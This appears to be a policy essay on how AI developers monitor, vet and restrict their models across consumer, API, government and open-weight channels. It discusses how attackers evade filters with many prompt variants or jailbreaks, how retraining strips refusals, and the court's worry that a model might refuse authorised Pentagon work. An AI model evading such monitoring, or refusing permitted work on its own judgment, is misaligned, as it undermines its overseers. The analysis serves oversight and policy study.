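Advertisers exert less pressure than one might expect. In July 2020 more than 1,000 companies stopped advertising on Facebook to protest against hate speech, yet its revenue from July to September was 22% higher than a year earlier. Facebook depended on millions of small advertisers, most of which stayed. ChatGPT's advertising business is younger and might be more vulnerable to a boycott, but OpenAI also has subscription revenue to rely on.

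### What social media companies learned

Social media companies faced the same problem of scale years earlier. Facebook began using software to look for suicidal posts in 2017, and said a year later that it had helped emergency services reach about 3,500 people, a tiny number for a site with more than two billion users. Human reviewers still checked the posts the software flagged before Facebook contacted emergency services.

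Human reviewers also make mistakes. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that Facebook's reviewers made the wrong decision in more than one case in ten. Many of those cases concerned a single post, whereas a reviewer at OpenAI may have to read weeks of conversation and decide whether the user means what they wrote.

Friends and strangers can report a threat posted on Facebook, but a threat typed to ChatGPT may have no other witness. Users can still report a harmful answer. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* describes a test in which most such reports got no response. The test was small and run by a campaign group critical of the company, but user reports can't make up for missed detection if nobody reads them.

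Some social media safety methods carry over to chatbots more easily. ChatGPT's age prediction is the same kind of system as YouTube's, according to Biometric Update's *For ChatGPT, OpenAI rolls out age inference system similar to YouTube’s*. Facebook also started publishing prevalence, an estimate from random samples of how much harmful material people see. This is more useful than a count of removals because it includes what moderators missed. OpenAI could publish a similar estimate in the safety reports it has promised every six months from early 2027. Rijo notes that it hasn't committed to publishing any particular figures, such as the error rate of its age predictions.

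### What an API-only seller can leave out

A company that sells only API access can't link teenagers' accounts to their parents, set quiet hours, check ages with selfies or collect emergency contacts, because the developers who build apps on its model control the interface and sign-up. Age prediction would also work badly, because the company often can't tell one of an app's users from another.

Many API sellers don't need these practices. A model that sorts invoices for an insurer, for example, doesn't need to suggest breaks or estimate users' ages. OpenAI makes this distinction among its own products. Business Today's *ChatGPT can suspend accounts over CSAM requests* reports that OpenAI's new warnings and automatic suspensions for people who request child sexual abuse material apply to personal accounts but not to business or education workspaces. The crime is just as serious in those workspaces,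 but the organisations that use them know who their users are.

A companion app built by an API customer needs these safeguards too. The app's owner can check ages and contact parents, and California's law puts its duties on the company that offers the chatbot to the public. A two-person start-up may lack the staff and clinicians to do this well. The API seller can help by training its model to respond safely to suicidal users, since every app built on the model gets that training. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model trained this way also benefits, until someone retrains it. The seller can also require crisis procedures in its contract and close the account of an app that ignores them, though that would cut off users in crisis as well.

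## Vetting and monitoring business and government customers

When a bank buys access to a model for 5,000 employees, the developer knows the bank's legal name, its address and who pays the bill. It may know almost nothing about what those employees type, because the bank has promised its clients confidentiality and wants the same promise from the developer. With a free chatbot, the developer can usually read the conversations but has to guess who is writing them.

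### What a check costs

Checking an organisation takes about the same work whether it spends a little or a lot. Suppose an employee needs five hours, at $100 an hour, to confirm that a company exists, that the applicant works there and that its plans make sense. The check costs $500, which is 0.05% of the first year's income from a contract worth $1 million a year. A free user who brings in $5 a year, the figure assumed earlier for ChatGPT, would take 100 years to bring in that much.

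An automated scan of an identity document is much cheaper. But even at $2, it would take 40% of the developer's yearly income from that user, and scanning the documents of 1.2 billion people would cost $2.4 billion. Many users would also leave rather than send in a passport.

A developer can avoid most of the expense of vetting customers by checking only those who ask for dangerous functions. Very few ChatGPT users want to write programs that break into computers, so OpenAI can give everyone else a model that refuses such requests and vet only the few who apply for a less restricted one.

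A company-wide check is cheap partly because the developer learns nothing about individual employees. The $500 check on the bank costs 10 cents for each of its 5,000 employees.

### OpenAI's tiers for security work

Daybreak is OpenAI's trusted-access programme for cybersecurity. It has had two tiers, Blue and Red, since August 2026 (OpenAI, *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*, 2026). Blue customers get fewer refusals from several general models when they do defensive work, such as analysing malware or responding to a break-in. Red customers can also develop exploits and, with the owner's permission, test whether they can break into a system. They can also use models that OpenAI built for security work.

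OpenAI reserves GPT-6 Astra's strongest hacking functions for customers with Red approval. As of November 2026, Blue customers who use Astra face the same safeguards as the general public. Customers with Red approval need a further approval to use GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model.

An individual who applies for Blue must be at least 18, have a paid plan and prove their identity. They also need a physical security key, a small device for signing in, so a stolen password alone isn't enough to take over the account. Organisations may have to describe their security skills, planned work and workspace. OpenAI then weighs the risk, the purpose and how much the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more widely. It can still refuse, and buying a large contract doesn't guarantee access.

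After OpenAI approves a company, an administrator still has to enable Daybreak for particular employees or projects. This partly makes up for OpenAI checking the company rather than its staff. A careful bank with 5,000 employees would enable it for 20 security engineers and leave everyone else with the ordinary model. If one of those engineers turns dishonest, the vetting offers little protection, and someone has to notice what that engineer is doing.

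### One Anthropic model, two sets of safeguards

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. When Anthropic launched them in June 2026, classifiers on Fable sent questions about hacking, and most questions about biology and chemistry, to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. They also rerouted suspected "distillation", in which someone collects Claude's answers to train a competing model. Anthropic said that fewer than 5% of sessions triggered rerouting, and that it had deliberately accepted some false alarms.

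Anthropic offered Mythos 5 without the hacking safeguards to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers in Project Glasswing, a programme it runs with the US government. It also planned to offer selected biology researchers a version of Fable without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the hacking safeguards still on. A vaccine laboratory could then use the model's knowledge of viruses without also getting help to attack computers.

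This arrangement works only for a hosted model, because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 differ only in their safeguards. Both launched at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, so customers can't pay extra to avoid the safeguards.

Both models have newer versions, and Anthropic's *Covered Models* still lists Mythos 5.2, from November 2026, as available only to approved partners.

### Who is left out

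Daybreak Red doesn't accept applications from individuals, though OpenAI says a few may have access as an exception. A freelance tester can't apply even with a client's written permission to attack its network, which is the work Red is meant for. A volunteer who maintains widely used software can apply for Blue, but Blue access brings no extra help from Astra.

A customer's location can also determine whether it gets access. eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) reports that Anthropic initially limited Mythos 5.1 to certain US organisations doing approved cybersecurity or life-sciences work. A hospital in Kenya would therefore have been excluded, however honest its staff were.

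OpenAI also forbids Daybreak customers from reselling their access or building it into a product for outsiders. Otherwise, it might vet one customer but end up serving hundreds of people it hasn't vetted. Security firms that want to serve their own clients have to use a separate partner programme.

These exclusions are a drawback of vetting, and they mostly affect people who can't easily prove they are trustworthy. Some of them will use an open-weight model instead, as Hugging Face did. Criminals can do that too, so vetting keeps dangerous help from them only to the extent that the restricted model is better than what they can download.

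### What zero data retention removes

Zero data retention weakens detection most when no single request looks bad. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will work. Suppose each version independently has a 1% chance of getting past the filter. After 300 versions, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. An investigator with the logs would quickly see the pattern, but if the logs weren't kept, there may be no record of the attempts.

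By default, OpenAI keeps API prompts and answers in its abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days. Approved customers can have their content left out of those logs through either "modified abuse monitoring" or zero data retention. Under the first, some features may still store content to work. The second also turns off storage in the main text services. In both cases, the customer becomes responsible for making its own users follow OpenAI's rules.

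Zero retention doesn't cover everything. OpenAI still keeps any image its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material, and a person reviews it. Fine-tuning isn't eligible either, so OpenAI stores the job and its files until the customer deletes them.

OpenAI can also withdraw the exemption from a particular customer. If it needs to investigate or prevent a severe risk, it may keep content that its classifiers flag and have people read it. It promises to give the customer written notice first, which is fair to an honest bank with one bad employee but would also warn a company that was itself planning an attack.

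### Who sees the prompts now

Anthropic's most capable models require data retention by default, and OpenAI's generally do not. After customers complained, Anthropic relaxed its 30-day rule only partly. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 still come with 30 days' retention, whichever cloud the customer uses. Some eligible customers can use Fable with zero retention for their own internal applications, but Anthropic calls this temporary and may withdraw it.

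The main arrangements in November 2026 were as follows.

| Arrangement | Who keeps the prompts | Who may read them | Who can act on misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API, default | OpenAI, for up to 30 days | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, zero retention | Nobody, apart from flagged images | Nobody at OpenAI, apart from flagged images | OpenAI, on what its automatic checks catch; the customer polices its own users |
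| OpenAI, zero retention with Private Safety Processing | The customer | The customer | OpenAI, on a limited alert; the customer |
| Anthropic's most capable models, default | Anthropic or the cloud company, for 30 days | Approved reviewers, usually after an automatic flag | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's Fable models, temporary zero retention | Nobody | Nobody | Anthropic, on what its real-time classifiers catch |
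| Anthropic, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | The customer, if it chooses | The customer | The customer, on the alerts it receives |

If one trader at a bank misuses a model, the bank is usually better placed than the developer to identify the trader and remove only that account. The developer therefore has a strong reason to call the bank before banning anyone.

### Buying through Amazon, Google or Microsoft

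Many organisations buy models through a cloud company that already holds their data. Anthropic's retention rule applies there too, but who holds the records depends on the service. AWS keeps them for Claude on Amazon Bedrock, and Google keeps them for Claude on its own platform. Amazon's customers can also buy a separate service called Claude Platform on AWS, for which Anthropic handles the records itself. Two companies that use Claude through Amazon could therefore have different people reading their flagged prompts.

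On Microsoft's service, a customer sets data retention separately for each Azure subscription, which is roughly a billing account. A customer whose subscription has zero retention has to open another one to use Fable under the default terms. A hospital group could then use an older, weaker Claude model for confidential patient records in the first subscription and let its programmers use Fable in the second.

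Resale also scatters the evidence, since a group with one account at Amazon and another at Google leaves half its trail with each.

### Keeping the logs with the customer

Both developers now propose to leave the records with the customer and let software search them.

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing, a system that looks for patterns across related exchanges in storage the customer controls. If the system finds a problem, OpenAI learns the category and severity but doesn't see the text. The customer gets the full alert and can show OpenAI the evidence to appeal. Customers must set up this system to use GPT-6 Cyber with zero retention, so even vetted customers can't use that model with no record at all.

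Anthropic designed Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with more than 100 customers, including some of the largest American banks. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that automated monitoring examines a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to build cyberweapons or the use of stolen passwords. Alerts go to the customer, whose own staff decide what to do. Anthropic doesn't charge for this, but customers who store the logs in their own cloud account pay for the storage.

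This should work well against a thief who has stolen a bank's API key, because the bank wants to catch him. It works much less well if the customer is the wrongdoer. A front company would receive the alert about its own attack and could ignore it. OpenAI's version handles this case better in theory, because OpenAI also receives a signal and can cut the customer off. However, its staff would have to decide whether to do so without reading the conversation.

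Good vetting therefore matters most for the customers whose use the developer can see least. A bank that regulators already supervise is a reasonable candidate for investigating itself, but an unknown start-up is not. Even honest small customers may have no one to read the alerts. Neither company's announcement gives a detection rate, so it is too early to say how much protection either system loses in exchange for privacy.

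### Cloud, on-premises and classified systems

The same problem is harder to solve with government customers. In an ordinary cloud deployment, the developer can run the same filters it runs for any business, but they sometimes interfere with an agency's work. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency and its suppliers to fix this.

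An on-premises deployment puts the model on the customer's own machines. The developer then has little more technical control than it has over weights that anyone can download, but it has given the weights to one known customer under a contract.

"Classified" describes who may use a system and how isolated it is, not who owns the servers. A classified system can run in a specially protected cloud or in a government building. Whether the developer can see anything depends on what the customer lets it connect and which of its staff have security clearance. Anthropic and OpenAI made very different arrangements with the Pentagon.

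### Limits that exist only in the contract

Anthropic supplied American defence and intelligence agencies with Claude Gov, a version of Claude, through other companies' platforms. Its terms were looser than the commercial ones. They allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

In its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (August 2026), the US District Court for the Northern District of California accepted Anthropic's account that it couldn't directly see a forbidden use or technically stop one, so those two limits on use were purely contractual. Claude Gov included software that gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic couldn't see the scores and the software couldn't block anything.

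Anthropic would therefore probably learn of a breach only if an official admitted it or someone leaked it. The Pentagon had vetted Anthropic far more thoroughly, investigating the company for 18 months before clearing it for top-secret work. That effort makes sense for an agreement worth up to $200 million.

The contract terms still seem to have mattered to the Pentagon. It demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses", and when Anthropic refused to drop the last two restrictions, the government labelled it a supply chain risk. Officials would have had less reason to fight over the terms if they had thought they could ignore them. Government lawyers read contracts, and many officials won't knowingly order a breach. But the Pentagon may also have objected on principle to a supplier setting limits. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that other companies would never hold "any veto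 power" over his department.

### OpenAI's cloud-only agreement

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement on 28 February 2026, the day after the government broke with Anthropic. It argued that earlier deals had relied too much on usage policies. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes three further protections. The models run only in the cloud, OpenAI runs and updates its own classifiers there, and OpenAI engineers and safety researchers with security clearances are involved.

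If this works as described, OpenAI has much more control than Anthropic had. It could block a request as it arrived, or notice that an office was using the model to track Americans. But a classifier works from the prompt, without information about the operation behind it. An analyst who asks the model to match two lists of addresses might be looking for foreign spies or for protesters, and the request could look the same in both cases.

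Cleared staff could ask what the lists are for, but OpenAI hasn't said how many such staff there will be or how much of the model's use they can watch. If a secret programme troubled them, they couldn't tell the public, but they could raise it with OpenAI colleagues who have the right clearance. The company could then end the contract, which is the remedy it names for a violation.

OpenAI claims that cloud-only deployment rules out fully autonomous weapons, because these would need a model running on the weapon itself. This is probably right for a drone that has to keep working when an enemy jams its radio, but less convincing for a weapon with a steady connection, which could in principle take instructions from a distant server. To prevent that use, OpenAI has to rely on its classifiers, its staff and the contract.

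The contract is weaker than OpenAI's summary of it. OpenAI calls the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons a red line, but the published clause forbids this only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI also says the current rules will keep applying under the agreement even if the government later changes them. The published passage gives a date for the weapons directive but doesn't specify which version of the surveillance laws applies.

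After critics called the terms vague, OpenAI added language on domestic surveillance, but The Intercept (2026) found that the company's muddled explanations raised further doubts. The new clause bars the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system to spy on Americans. It also covers data bought from commercial brokers, which closes an important gap. But anyone enforcing it would have to show what officials intended, and the evidence would probably be classified.

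### Control through the next model

By the time of the August order, the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during military operations. S&P Global reported that the government's lawyer had conceded at an earlier hearing that there was no evidence Anthropic could update the model on Pentagon systems without the department's consent. But he was worried about what Anthropic might put into future updates.

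A developer with no access to a classified network still decides how to train the next model it delivers. Refusal training works on such a network even though the developer's filters and bans don't work there. Military customers also need new versions often. In Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas says that AI in three months will be "totally different" from today's.

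Katsas later wrote the majority opinion in a 2–1 ruling for the Pentagon by a federal appeals court in Washington. That case was under a different law from the California one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges pointed to Anthropic's statement that it builds restrictions into Claude. They found it reasonable to fear that the company might make a model refuse work that the Pentagon considered authorised. Anthropic's good intentions didn't matter, because the definition depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

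The Pentagon can test each model before deploying it, as Anthropic had told the same court, according to Axios. Testing would show whether a model openly refuses to plan surveillance, and the department could then reject the model or negotiate. Testing might miss a restriction that appears only in rare circumstances, which is a problem with any company's models. After the ruling, a developer that builds limits into a model for the military risks losing the customer, even if the developer can't access the model once it is running.

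## Companies that release some models openly and keep others closed

Anthropic and Z.AI handle risk differently, but they also answer to different governments and serve different customers, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from how they release their models. The comparison is easier within Meta, OpenAI or Google, because each publishes the weights of some models and keeps others on its own servers. However, a company usually publishes its weaker models, so an open model may be less dangerous than the company's hosted one only because it can do less.

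### Meta's framework

Meta launched its open-weight Llama family in February 2023 to set itself apart from rivals that sold access to closed models. Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) notes that Meta's commitment to open models has since become less clear, as the company has mixed open releases with proprietary ones. Muse Spark, released in April 2026, was Meta's first AI model without open weights, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*.

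That month Meta also rewrote its safety rules. Version 2 of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of control over AI. Meta first rates each frontier model as it would be without safeguards:

- **Moderate or lower** means that the model could not be a material factor in any of the catastrophes Meta has analysed.
- **High** means that releasing the model could make it a material factor in one of them.
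- **Critical** means that merely continuing to develop the model could do so, or that the model would be essential to a catastrophe and Meta cannot reduce the risk in the planned form of release.

Under its framework, Meta may release a high-risk model only if safeguards reduce the risk to "moderate or lower". The same limit applies whether Meta publishes the weights or puts the model in its own apps, so the framework applies a form of outcome equivalence as company policy.

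Meta plans for different attacks depending on how it will release a model. If it will host the model, it assumes that someone will try to jailbreak it through the API. If it plans to publish the weights or sell fine-tuning, it also assumes that someone will retrain the model, so it trains a copy on a dangerous subject to estimate how capable the model could become.

In cybersecurity, Meta starts with simple hacking puzzles and gives the model ten attempts at each. If the model solves fewer than 75% in every category, Meta rates its risk moderate or lower. If it reaches 75% in any category, Meta treats it as high-risk until Meta has run harder tests, such as an attack on a simulated company network. If a model solved 70% of the puzzles as it stands and 80% after retraining, Meta could host it without the harder tests but would have to run them before publishing the weights. In effect, this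 gives open models a lower threshold, as Tse and colleagues recommend.

The framework is weaker on refusals. Meta's example of an acceptable result in biology is a model that refuses or safely answers at least 80% of requests on a test called BioTIER, and at least 40% when the requests come with typical jailbreaks. If each jailbreak independently had a 60% chance of working, someone who tried three would have about a 94% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.4³). Meta might notice the repeated attempts on its own servers, but nobody would notice them on a home computer. Meta says it may raise these figures where the form of release increases the risk.

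A high rating also obliges Meta to protect the weights against theft, which makes little sense if Meta is about to publish them. The rules are consistent only if Meta publishes only models that it rates moderate or lower even without safeguards, or if the duty to protect the weights ends once Meta decides to publish them.

In the first version, from February 2025, a model counted as high risk only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. The new version also counts models that would contribute substantially to one, but it relaxes the instruction for high-risk models from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".

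When Meta rates a model's risk, it counts only catastrophes that people could not cause with existing tools other than general-purpose AI. It therefore compares the model with a world that has no such AI, and can't lower the rating just because a Chinese company has already published a similar model. Either the Chief AI Officer, Alexandr Wang, or the Director of Alignment and Risk, who reports to him, decides whether to release a model. Wang also runs the laboratory that builds the models, so neither is independent of it.

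### Muse Spark as a hosted model

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April 2026, rates the model high-risk in chemistry and biology before safeguards. Meta's tests could not rule out that the model would contribute to a weapon. With safeguards in place, Meta lowered the rating to "moderate or lower" and approved the model for its Meta AI assistant.

The safeguards included refusals, tools to detect people who repeatedly tried to misuse the model, and longer-term monitoring of suspicious users. Only refusals that Meta had trained into the model would have remained in place if the weights were released. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) adds that the company monitors live traffic because no set of tests is exhaustive.

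Muse Spark refused 98% of the BioTIER requests, far above the 80% in Meta's example. But Meta tested the complete hosted system, so the figure doesn't show how often the model would refuse if only its weights were released.

Meta tested hacking requests on Muse Spark alone and on Meta AI, the finished product, which adds protections around the model. Attacks succeeded 9.0% of the time against Muse Spark and 8.2% against Meta AI, so nearly all the resistance in this test came from the model's training. That resistance would carry over to an open release, but retraining can remove it. In a test of Meta's general content rules, attackers who adapted over several messages got Muse Spark to break the rules in 44.6% of attempts, compared with 31.7% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

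Publishing Muse Spark might still have added less danger than its high rating suggests, because people who wanted help with biological or chemical weapons could already download a model about as good. Meta tested Muse Spark and three unnamed open-weight models on steps where people trying to make weapons often fail. Muse Spark scored 50.0 on the biological steps, compared with 56.3 for the best open model, and 66.7 on the chemical steps, compared with 53.3. Both scored 92.0 on carrying out an attack.

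Meta had commercial reasons to host Muse Spark too. The Decoder points out that Meta's enormous spending on AI has to start paying for itself. At the launch, Wang said Meta had "plans to open-source future versions". He later said the company generally keeps its most advanced technology closed for security and performance reasons, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*. Since he gave both reasons at once, his explanation doesn't show whether Meta would have published Muse Spark if the safety tests had gone better.

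### Muse Glimmer and the promised weights

On 10 August 2026 Meta released Muse Glimmer and said it would publish the weights of the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2 "in the next few weeks", as Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reported. TechCentral.ie describes Glimmer as a 30-billion-parameter model derived from Muse Spark, with a permissive Apache 2.0 licence.

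Glimmer may not have needed a full safety report. Meta's framework covers a model if its training took at least 10²⁶ operations, or if it is likely to surpass existing models in a dangerous field or match one that Meta has already found to be high-risk. Glimmer is a small model derived from Muse Spark, so it probably meets none of these conditions unless it kept most of the larger model's knowledge of chemistry and biology.

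The larger release took 66 days. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced on 15 October that the model could be downloaded. Arab48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026), citing the technology site SiliconANGLE, reports that the model is based on Muse Spark 1.2 and had further safety training for use outside Meta's own services.

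Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters but uses only 42 billion for each word fragment, and Meta says it runs on two Apple Mac Studio computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each. A small criminal group could therefore run it in an office, where no hosting company could monitor its use.

Meta says the extra training produced "strong safeguards" and that the model met the release thresholds in the company's Superintelligence Scaling Framework. The April document had a different name, so the rules may have changed as well. Meta published a model card with test results and promised a full evaluation report "soon".

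Meta had also released the hosted Muse Spark about three weeks before its full report. The order matters more when Meta releases a model's weights, because it can't recall them if an outside biologist finds a mistake in the report.

The announcement also leaves open the main question of why Meta considered the model safe to publish. In April Meta rated Muse Spark high-risk without safeguards, and in October it published a later version that was presumably at least as capable. Meta may have removed dangerous knowledge, or improved tests may have shown less danger than it had feared. But if it relied on the additional safety training, the case for release is weak, because other researchers have undone the best such defences with several hundred steps of retraining. The most useful evidence would be the score of a copy that Meta had deliberately retrained for harm. The April framework calls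 for this test, but the announcement doesn't include a result.

### Muse Wonder

Meta kept a stronger model, Muse Wonder, on its own servers. Help Net Security's *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (2026), published two days before the open release, reports that Meta could not rule out high risk in chemistry and biology without safeguards, but assessed the risk as moderate or lower with them.

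The first Muse Spark received these ratings. If Muse Spark Open received them too, Meta has accepted that trained refusals can make a high-risk model safe to publish, and it could publish Muse Wonder on the same grounds. If Muse Spark Open was below the high level even without safeguards, Meta's rule is consistent, but Meta still needs to explain how Muse Spark became less dangerous between April and October.

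The timing fits a simpler rule of publishing a model once a better one is ready to sell. That would protect Meta's income, but the delay would depend on Meta's product schedule, not on how long hospitals need to repair their computers.

European law gives Meta a modest reason to release models openly, but TechCentral.ie overstates it by linking Muse Spark Open to the exemptions for open-source models. Muse Spark Open's licence lets "many developers" use the model for free, on limited commercial terms, so the licence probably doesn't count as free and open-source under the Commission's guidelines. Glimmer's licence should meet those guidelines. TechCentral.ie also reports that Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice, so Meta has not promised to follow the code's safety chapter for either model.

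### OpenAI's two releases in one week

OpenAI published gpt-oss on 5 August 2025 and released GPT-5, a hosted model, two days later. It assessed both under its Preparedness Framework. The retrained copies of gpt-oss stayed below the "High" level in biology, but OpenAI treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 as High in biology and chemistry as a precaution.

According to the GPT-5 system card, that rating triggered safeguards that mostly depend on OpenAI hosting the model. Automated monitors check conversations about biology and can block answers, and OpenAI can ban accounts. The gpt-oss model card instead warns developers that they may need to add their own safeguards to match the protection on OpenAI's services.

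OpenAI therefore applied the same threshold to both models but accepted less protection for gpt-oss because it thought that model could do less harm. It also tested gpt-oss for a kind of attack that matters less for GPT-5, because outsiders can't retrain GPT-5's weights on their own computers.

After releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI offered $500,000 in prizes to people who found new flaws in it. The company could apply what it learned to later models.

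OpenAI had also delayed gpt-oss in July for more safety tests. Altman pointed out that nobody could pull the weights back once they were released. The delay is some evidence that the company takes the difference between open and closed releases seriously, although waiting a few weeks is a much smaller sacrifice than cancelling a release.

### Google's shorter tests for Gemma

Google publishes the weights of its Gemma models but not those of its more capable Gemini models, which it hosts. Both are built from the same research. Google's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. The framework recommends protecting the weights of such models from theft, so publishing them would be inconsistent with it.

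In its 2025 technical report on Gemma 3, Google argued that testing a more capable model in depth often provides enough assurance about a weaker one. It therefore ran a shorter set of tests on Gemma 3 and reserved detailed tests for models that seemed unusually risky. Because Gemma 3 had improved at science, Google added multiple-choice questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards, and concluded that the model had little knowledge in these areas.

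This shortcut is reasonable when the stronger model would be harmless even without its safeguards. If Gemini can't help someone make a nerve agent after Google has removed its refusals, a weaker Gemma probably can't either. The argument fails if Gemini is acceptable only because filters block its answers, since a downloaded Gemma has no such filters. Gemma then has to be weak enough to be safe without them. Google reported later in 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached an early-warning threshold for hacking, so Google can rely less on tests of Gemini as Gemma catches up.

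Google has sometimes documented its open Gemma models sooner than its closed Gemini models. It published the Gemma 3 report when it released the model, but the public could try Gemini 2.5 Pro for about three weeks before its model card appeared. Developers who download a model need a technical report to build on it, so Google had a practical reason to publish Gemma's promptly.

In late 2025 Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that Gemma, a Google model whose weights were already public, had invented an accusation of sexual misconduct against her. Google removed the model from AI Studio, a website where people could question it directly, but kept it available to developers. Unlike OpenAI, which had corrected GPT-4o, Google could not correct the copies people had already downloaded.

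### One model released in stages

Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages, first to vetted security partners, then to API customers, and finally to anyone who wanted the weights. At each stage it lost some control over how people used the model.

The model is the same at each step of this sequence, so the effect of the channel is clearer than in the comparison between Gemma and Gemini. But the staging protects people only if Z.AI learns of a problem before the last step and is willing to stop. It planned to hold back the weights for just two weeks. Anthropic took ten days to investigate one espionage campaign after detecting it, so Z.AI had little time to find a serious attack, understand it and change its mind.

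Announcing the date in advance also made the monitored stage less informative. A criminal who knows he can download GLM-5.3 in two weeks has good reason to avoid the API, where Z.AI might catch him. The misuse that Z.AI sees will come mostly from careless people, so if it sees little misuse in those two weeks, it can conclude little about what more careful people will do. The early access was probably more useful to the security partners, who could start repairing their own systems.

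Mistral is harder to assess. TechCentral.ie reports that it has released Large 4, a trillion-parameter model meant to challenge China's lead in open weights, but does not describe a staged release or any safety results. EU rules may require Mistral to show more than it has to elsewhere. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per active parameter for each word fragment. If Large 4 used all its parameters for each fragment, it would pass the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations after about 1.7 trillion fragments, and developers commonly train large models on far more. If it activates only a small share of its parameters, as Muse Spark Open does, it could need many times as many fragments to reach the threshold.

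### The cases compared

The table covers what each company did or reported around the time of release.

| Open model | Hosted comparison | Rules and tests for the open model | Evidence published at release | What the company could do afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Muse Glimmer | Muse Spark | Probably too weak to fall under the framework for frontier models | Size and licence reported; no safety results in the coverage cited here | Publish a better version |
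| Meta's Muse Spark Open | Muse Wonder | Superintelligence Scaling Framework; extra safety training | Model card; full report promised | Publish a better version; outside hosts can filter their own customers |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss | GPT-5 | Preparedness Framework; harmful retraining | Model card and research paper | Pay outsiders to find flaws and use the results in later models |
| Google's Gemma 3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Frontier Safety Framework; shorter tests than for Gemini | Technical report | Remove Gemma from its own website |
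| Z.AI's GLM-5.3 | The same model on Z.AI's API | Vetted partners, then API access, then weights | Plan for a two-week delay and stronger controls | Filter requests and close accounts on its own API only |
| Mistral's Large 4 | Not specified | No sequence or tests reported by TechCentral.ie | Size reported | Publish a better version |

### Whether the open models are safer because they are weaker

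Limited ability explains most of the safety case for gpt-oss and Gemma 3. This protection, unlike a filter, still works on a stranger's computer.

This may not last as companies improve their open models. Developers have little reason to choose an American open model that does their work worse than a Chinese one. In Meta's test results, as reported by Arab48, Muse Spark Open scored 76.4 on a coding test, compared with 85 for Moonshot's open Kimi K3, though Muse Spark Open led on a test of choosing and using tools. If Meta wants to catch up in coding, it will have to release a stronger model, and a model that is better at programming will probably also be better at hacking.

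A company may publish a dangerous model, and keeping a more dangerous one closed does not make the published model safer. For example, Z.AI published GLM-5.3, which came close to the hacking abilities of the restricted Mythos in Anthropic's tests.

The other companies might not hold a stronger open model to their present thresholds. The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework allows it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. An open model from another company could meet that condition, and OpenAI could then publish a model it would previously have withheld. DeepSeek's written rule also changes with the competition, because it ties the treatment of a new model to the best open model already available.

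Meta's April framework is firmer in one respect, because it measures danger against a world without general-purpose AI. But Meta can rewrite the framework, and it renamed its rules within about six months. A more convincing test would come if Meta promised an open model, found that a retrained copy was high-risk, and cancelled the release despite the cost to its business. Muse Wonder doesn't provide that test yet, because Meta has a commercial reason to keep its best model closed. That reason will weaken once Meta has a better model to sell, and Meta will then have to decide whether Wonder is dangerous enough to keep closed.

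## Whether safety outcomes can be compared across channels

Meta's rules require a rating of "moderate or lower" for every model, whether it runs on Meta's servers or on someone else's computer. This treats the two channels equally only if "moderate" means about the same level of danger in both. A regulator that set a single limit on residual risk would face the same problem with every developer, because it would have to measure hosted and downloadable models on one scale.

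### Adding up the risk

For deliberate misuse, a model's residual risk over a year is a sum over types of attacker:

*R* = Σ (*n* × *f* × *u* × *h*)

For each type of attacker, *n* is the number who try to use the model, *f* is the chance that its safeguards fail to stop one of them, *u* is how much the model then adds to that attacker's chance of success, and *h* is the harm a successful attack does. Each type needs its own values because a filter that stops almost every amateur may stop few professionals.

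Suppose a company hosts a strong model and a competitor publishes the weights of a weaker one. Suppose also that the open model's safeguards fail every time, because even amateurs can download a copy that someone else has stripped of its refusals.

| Model and attacker | Attackers a year | Safeguards fail | Added chance of success | Harm per success | Expected harm a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
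| Hosted, amateurs | 1,000 | 2% | 5% | $1 million | $1 million |
| Hosted, skilled groups | 10 | 20% | 7% | $100 million | $14 million |
| Open, amateurs | 1,000 | 100% | 0.5% | $1 million | $5 million |
| Open, skilled groups | 10 | 100% | 1% | $100 million | $10 million |

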